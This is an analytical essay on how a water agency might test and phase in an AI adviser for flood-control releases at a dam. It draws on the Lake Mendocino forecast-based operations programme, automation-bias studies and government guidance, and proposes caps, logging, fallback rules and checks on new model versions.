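An agency has to decide how much to test an AI adviser before anyone acts on its advice. At Lake Mendocino, engineers tested forecast-based rules in simulations, ran them beside real operations, and used them with a limited amount of water under temporary permission before the Corps wrote a rule into the manual. Agencies could introduce AI advisers in the same stages. But this process may be too slow for software that changes every few months. It also relies on a person to approve each water release, and that approval may be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

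### The case for copying Lake Mendocino

Staged deployment limited the harm from unforeseen mistakes, such as the missed storm of February 2019, because it capped how much extra water operators could hold. It also revealed overlooked problems, such as the flooding of a campground road. An AI adviser may fail in less predictable ways than a forecast, which makes starting small more important.

Running a tool without acting on its advice also gives operators time to learn where it fails. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers based on observation and interviews, found that as controllers work, they continually refine their sense of how far to trust each tool, and that this judgement helps keep the system safe.

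Jasperse and colleagues warn that their results apply only to Lake Mendocino, because every watershed is different. Another agency therefore can't copy the volumes or forecast limits, but it can take the same steps in the same order.

### The case that the path is too slow

The Corps approved Lake Mendocino's manual 11 years after the steering committee formed. Even if a study of another dam took only four years, a developer that releases a new model every four months would release 12 in that time. The agency could approve a model that the developer no longer supports.

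Medical research already has this problem. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, allowed no changes to the software they were testing, not even bug fixes. They published their results in September 2026, but the tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

The gains may also be too small to justify a long study. If an adviser saved 5,000 acre-feet every year, the water would be worth $2.5 million a year at $500 per acre-foot. If it saved that much only one year in five, the average would be $500,000 a year, and a $5 million study would take ten years to pay for itself.

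However, an agency wouldn't have to repeat the whole process for each version. Much of the time at Lake Mendocino went into showing that forecasts could safely guide the dam's operation and then revising the manual. An agency could spend years deciding how much water an adviser may put at risk, then run each new version through the same tests within weeks. This is an inference, since no agency has approved successive versions of an AI adviser this way at any dam in the Lake Mendocino programme.

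Deploying AI too quickly could also be hard to undo. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, exposing themselves to cyber attacks they still struggle to prevent. They also expect AI to replace some staff, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course.

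### The case that human approval is a weak safeguard

Corps staff decided every flood-pool release during the Lake Mendocino trials, so a bad recommendation could do harm only if a person accepted it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that human approval turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions to check. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

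*Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found severe automation bias among radiologists. The 27 participants read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers.

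More recent studies of doctors also find some over-reliance. *AISIM*, a 2025 study of radiologists and general practitioners, found that the odds of a doctor's diagnosis matching the AI's suggestions were 3.8 times as high when the doctor used the tool, even when its top three suggestions were all wrong. Cusacovich and colleagues tested 13 family doctors in 260 simulated consultations. The doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 62 per cent of cases without the AI and 75 per cent with it. When the AI was wrong, the doctors agreed with it 56 per cent of the time if they could see its advice and 39 per cent if they couldn't, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the tool.

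The best evidence that experts can catch bad advice comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a simulated ward, 38 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses, saw an AI recommendation, and said whether they would stop a machine from carrying it out. They would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29 per cent of the safe ones.

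In that experiment, one in three recommendations was unsafe. Suppose that only one in 100 is unsafe in real use, and that doctors respond at the same rates. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would reject 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and about 287 of the 990 safe ones. About 97 per cent of their rejections would be mistakes. An agency that saw this might press staff to accept more advice, which could let more unsafe recommendations through.

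The doctors also had advantages that a dam operator may lack. They faced no time pressure, they chose a dose before seeing the advice, and the unsafe doses were extreme. An AI adviser's mistake at a dam could be much less obvious, such as holding water back a day too long.

These studies may have reached different results because their participants and tasks differed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. When such experts did show automation bias, the evidence was much weaker than in studies of paid online workers with no stake in the result.

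Training and testing may also affect how people respond to advice. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft, then showed them advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. What they were told about testing had little effect on a comparison group of 702 young people with some university education. But the cadets were also better at the task, so training in the use of AI may not fully explain the differences between the groups.

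If dam operators respond like the cadets, an adviser that passes a stage of testing will gain influence over them, which is desirable only if the test was good. Too little trust can also be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

A more detailed display doesn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. With a more detailed display, participants followed correct advice 77 per cent of the time instead of 68, but overrode wrong advice 35 per cent of the time instead of 44. They made more correct decisions overall, but these figures imply that the display does more harm than good if following wrong advice is more than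 about 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. At a dam, where the first mistake can cause a flood and the second usually wastes water, the ratio could be far higher.

None of these participants operated dams. The evidence supports keeping a person in charge, but not assuming that they will catch a subtle mistake. An agency can measure how often its own operators catch such mistakes.

### Official guidance on AI in infrastructure

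In December 2025, nine government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued voluntary guidance on AI in systems that control physical equipment. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, led the work with its Australian counterpart. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), lists dam control among the systems that can harm people.

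The guidance warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems, because they can invent plausible but false information. It accepts AI models that support an operator's decisions. A recommendation to keep water in a flood pool is close to the boundary between these two uses, because a person decides but may depend heavily on the advice.

CISA and its partners recommend testing a system away from live equipment first, recording its inputs and outputs, and setting thresholds for returning to a method without AI. They also advise organisations to check whether an established tool would do the job. For a dam, that means comparing the adviser with both the old curve and a simple rule based on the five-day inflow forecast.

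The US standards agency NIST is preparing more detailed advice on AI in critical infrastructure. This will cover water, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Sheh and Stanley's *Concept Note* (2026) lists the needs the advice should address, including predictable behaviour, explanations, and systems that fail safely. An agency can't yet use these aims to decide how much testing is enough.

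### Five stages for an AI adviser

The scheme below adapts the staged approach used at Lake Mendocino to an AI adviser at a Corps dam. The last column separates what has been tried at dams from what is inference.

| Stage | Who signs | What sends the adviser back | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on past and artificial floods | District engineers, after outside review | A worse flood than under the old curve | Tried with forecasts; repeated runs are inference |
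| Shadow operation | The dam's water manager and the river forecasters | Late advice, or results no better than a simple rule | Tried with forecasts; drills with planted errors are inference |
| Limited volume, temporary permission | The Corps division commander, with the supplier's agreement | A storm that leaves too little time to release the water | Tried with forecasts; use with an AI adviser is inference |
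| Written rule with discretion | The division commander, after public comment | Operators who no longer catch planted errors | Tried with forecasts; rules for new versions are inference |
| Wider limits | The division commander, on the forecasters' and operators' advice | A fall in the agreed measures of skill | Proposed at Lake Mendocino, but the limit has not grown |

Other public systems could use the same order with a different limit. A power company, for example, could limit how much electricity an adviser may propose to reroute.

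### Tests on past and artificial floods

Tests would first have to show that no test flood is worse under the adviser's recommendations than under the old curve. Engineers can run these tests on hindcasts of past storms, and on the same storms enlarged to sizes not yet seen at the dam. Outside experts should check the work. At Lake Mendocino, the reviewers were a consultant, a university scientist and an engineer from another Corps district.

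Wilson and colleagues propose a broader test for forecast-based rules. Engineers would run each rule through many simulated futures, even thousands, instead of looking for the rule that does best under one set of probabilities. For each future, they would measure the rule's *regret*, which is how much worse it did than the best option for that future.

For example, suppose that holding 5,000 acre-feet saves $2.5 million of water in a dry spell but adds $40 million of damage if a storm arrives without enough warning. Holding the water then has a regret of $40 million in the stormy future, and releasing it has a regret of $2.5 million in the dry one. If *p* is the chance of such a storm, the expected regrets are equal when

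40*p* = 2.5 × (1 − *p*)

which gives a *p* of about 6 per cent. Above that, the agency should release the water. The simulations would show which conditions, such as wet soil or a slow-moving storm, push the chance past this point.

Wilson and colleagues also suggest setting such tipping points in advance, so operators know when to switch from one set of rules to another. Machine-learning models trained on past data could estimate the regret of each option during a storm. These proposals concern reservoirs directly but are untested. Wilson and colleagues call using such methods for short-term decisions "new territory" and recommend research on switching rules.

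Testing a language model differs from testing a forecast-based rule because the model may give different answers to the same question. CISA notes that developers usually build in some randomness. An adviser that gave dangerous advice in 1 per cent of runs would have an 82 per cent chance of passing 20 runs of the same flood. Engineers would need about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the dangerous advice at least once. They also need floods that weren't in the model's training data, so artificial floods matter more than they did at Lake Mendocino.

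### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the adviser makes recommendations every day but nobody acts on them. Engineers simulate the lake as if it followed the advice, as they did at Lake Mendocino, and compare the result with the real lake and with a simulation that follows the five-day rule. The adviser should have to deliver its advice on time through at least one full wet season, and save more water than the five-day rule without adding to flood risk.

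The shadow season tests the software but not how people use it. A forecast-based rule produces a number that engineers can check without involving the operator. An AI adviser also explains and persuades, so its effect depends partly on how operators respond. If operators see the advice during the shadow season, it may influence the real releases and spoil the comparison. Hiding the advice avoids this problem but prevents operators from learning where it fails.

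A reasonable compromise is to have operators commit to the day's release before they see the advice. The agency could also run simulator drills in which some recommendations are deliberately wrong. If operators catch 17 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent, so one drill isn't enough.

### Limited volume and written permission

The next step is to let operators act on the advice with a small volume of water. For a Corps dam, this requires a deviation. If the adviser can recommend releasing water from the supply pool, the supplier should also have to agree.

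A cap limits the harm at one dam, but many dams could use the same AI model. If the same mistake leads 20 dams to each hold 5,000 acre-feet they should have released, the total is 100,000 acre-feet. Dams can also share a forecast error, and an AI adviser adds another possible source of shared mistakes. Agencies should therefore record which dams use which model, and regional officials should limit the total volume that any one model can affect.

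After several seasons, the Corps could write the adviser into the manual while leaving the decision to the operator. The manual should specify the tests an adviser must pass instead of naming a product, because the product will change. It should also define the calculation that limits how much water operators may hold, to avoid a dispute like the one about the predicted lake level in Wivenhoe's manual.

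Operators also need protection from blame when they reject advice in good faith. The manual could include a rule that the adviser's recommendation does not count as standard practice and that operators may depart from it if they record a reason. This proposal is an inference, since nobody has tested whether such a rule changes what operators do.

### Wider limits and quiet winters

The agency could raise the cap when forecasts, the adviser and the operators all meet agreed standards. The standard for forecasts depends on how quickly the dam can release water. At Lake Mendocino's safe release rate, releasing 5,000 acre-feet takes about one day and releasing 11,650 takes about two and a third. The water then takes one to three days to travel downstream, so the smaller release needs two to four days' warning and the larger needs about three and a half to five and a half.

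A run of winters without trouble should not be enough to raise the cap. The chance of at least one 100-year flood in three years is

1 − 0.99³ = 3 per cent

Even an adviser that would mishandle every such flood has a 97 per cent chance of getting through three winters without revealing the fault. An official who initially thought this fault 50 per cent likely should still think it about 49 per cent likely afterwards. The chance of seeing at least one such flood at the dam reaches 50 per cent only after 69 years.

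Combining results from several dams helps somewhat. Twenty dams over three winters give 60 dam-years and a 45 per cent chance of at least one 100-year flood, if the floods are independent. But one storm often affects several dams, so the chance is lower.

Quiet winters do show how often the adviser raises false alarms, stops working or annoys its users. They may also make operators less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more over-reliance errors when automation had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Before raising the cap, an agency should therefore repeat the drills and check that operators still catch planted errors.

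### An adviser that may recommend holding 5,000 acre-feet

A hypothetical reservoir has the same dimensions as Lake Mendocino but still follows its old rule curve. The Corps allows an AI adviser there to recommend holding up to 5,000 acre-feet above the winter curve, which is below the 5,825 acre-feet that would require a major deviation at Lake Mendocino. Conventional software enforces the cap, so the adviser can't exceed it whatever it writes.

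Each morning, the operator enters a planned release. The adviser then shows the likely results of holding 0, 2,500 or 5,000 acre-feet and recommends one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which also offers several plans, as one of the first AI decision-support tools in a power-grid control room. The operator can accept, change or reject the recommendation, or ask a senior colleague to look at it. In the intensive-care study by Festor and colleagues, doctors stopped 83 per cent of unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent counting those for which they requested senior help.

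The log records each decision:

| Entry | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and instructions | To rerun the advice later |
| Gauge readings and forecasts, with their times | To judge the decision on what people knew then |
| The operator's plan before seeing the advice | To measure the adviser's influence |
| The recommendation and the stated chance of a dangerous storm | To check whether the probabilities are accurate |
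| The operator's decision and reason | To protect a reasoned refusal |
| What the old curve and the five-day rule required | To show whether the adviser adds anything |
| Later inflow, lake level and river flow | To compare the result with the prediction |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a similar model from air traffic control, where controllers can accept, override or modify the AI's advice and the system logs every action. Supervisors can switch the AI off.

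The agency can also use the log to measure over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a suitable measure, which counts how often a person abandons a correct judgement because of wrong advice. Suppose the operator and adviser disagree on 40 mornings in a winter, and engineers later decide, using only what was known at the time, that the adviser was wrong on 10 of them. If the operator gave up a sound plan on 6 of those 10, the over-reliance rate is 60 per cent. If the operator also rejected good advice on 9 of the other 30, the rate of unjustified rejection is 30 per cent.

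Overriding the advice should take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

### The fallback rule

The operator should never hold more water than the dam can release before a storm. The limit for each day is:

water held = daily release × (days of reliable warning − days of travel downstream)

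Three days of warning minus two days of travel leaves one day for releases, so at 5,000 acre-feet a day the limit is 5,000 acre-feet. If other streams have filled half the river's spare capacity, the daily release and the limit both fall to 2,500 acre-feet. This part of the example is based on evidence from water management, because it rearranges the calculation that set the warning time for Lake Mendocino.

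The operator returns to the old curve if any of these things happens:

- The adviser gives no recommendation by a set hour, or a gauge it depends on fails.
- The official forecast of inflow over the next five days passes a fixed trigger, such as the 15,000 acre-feet in the Corps's three-curve rule.
- The inflow or soil wetness is outside the range that engineers tested.
- The chance of a storm arriving with too little warning passes the tipping point, which was 6 per cent in the earlier example.

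Returning to the curve means releasing the extra water before the river floods. If the adviser fails after flooding has begun, releasing that water could make the flood worse, so the operator should instead follow the manual's ordinary flood rules, which don't require AI.

The fallback works only if staff can still run the dam without the adviser, and CISA warns that relying on AI can erode the skills they need. People may also keep repeating an AI's mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants sorted images of cells and the AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. Participants who used the AI got 35 per cent of these images wrong, while those without it got 4 per cent wrong. In a second phase, the error rates for the same type were 24 per cent for the AI group and 6 per cent for the group without it. The rate was 15 per cent among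 people who had been warned that the AI could make mistakes. Operators should therefore know about the adviser's past errors and regularly practise without it.

### When the developer updates the model

The agency should treat a new version as a new adviser, even if the developer calls the change minor. The old version stays in use while the agency takes these steps:

1. Run both versions on every day in the log and on all the test floods, repeating each test to allow for random variation.
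2. Have engineers examine every case in which the recommended volume differs by more than a set amount, such as 500 acre-feet.
3. Reject the new version if it makes any test flood worse, even if its average result improves.
4. Run it in shadow operation for at least a month of the wet season, including one storm.
5. Have the dam's water manager sign the change, and keep the old version available in case of problems.

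If the new version recommends a different volume on many days, it should run in shadow operation for a full season. Agencies should also run the tests when the adviser's instructions, reference documents or source of forecasts change, because any of these changes can alter its advice.

The contract with the developer should prohibit automatic updates and require support for the old version long enough for the tests. CISA also recommends that vendors tell operators when they learn that an AI system can give improper advice, and that operators control when to disable AI features. If the developer withdraws the old version before the new one has passed, the dam returns to its rule curve until the tests are complete. At most, it loses the chance to hold 5,000 acre-feet during that time.
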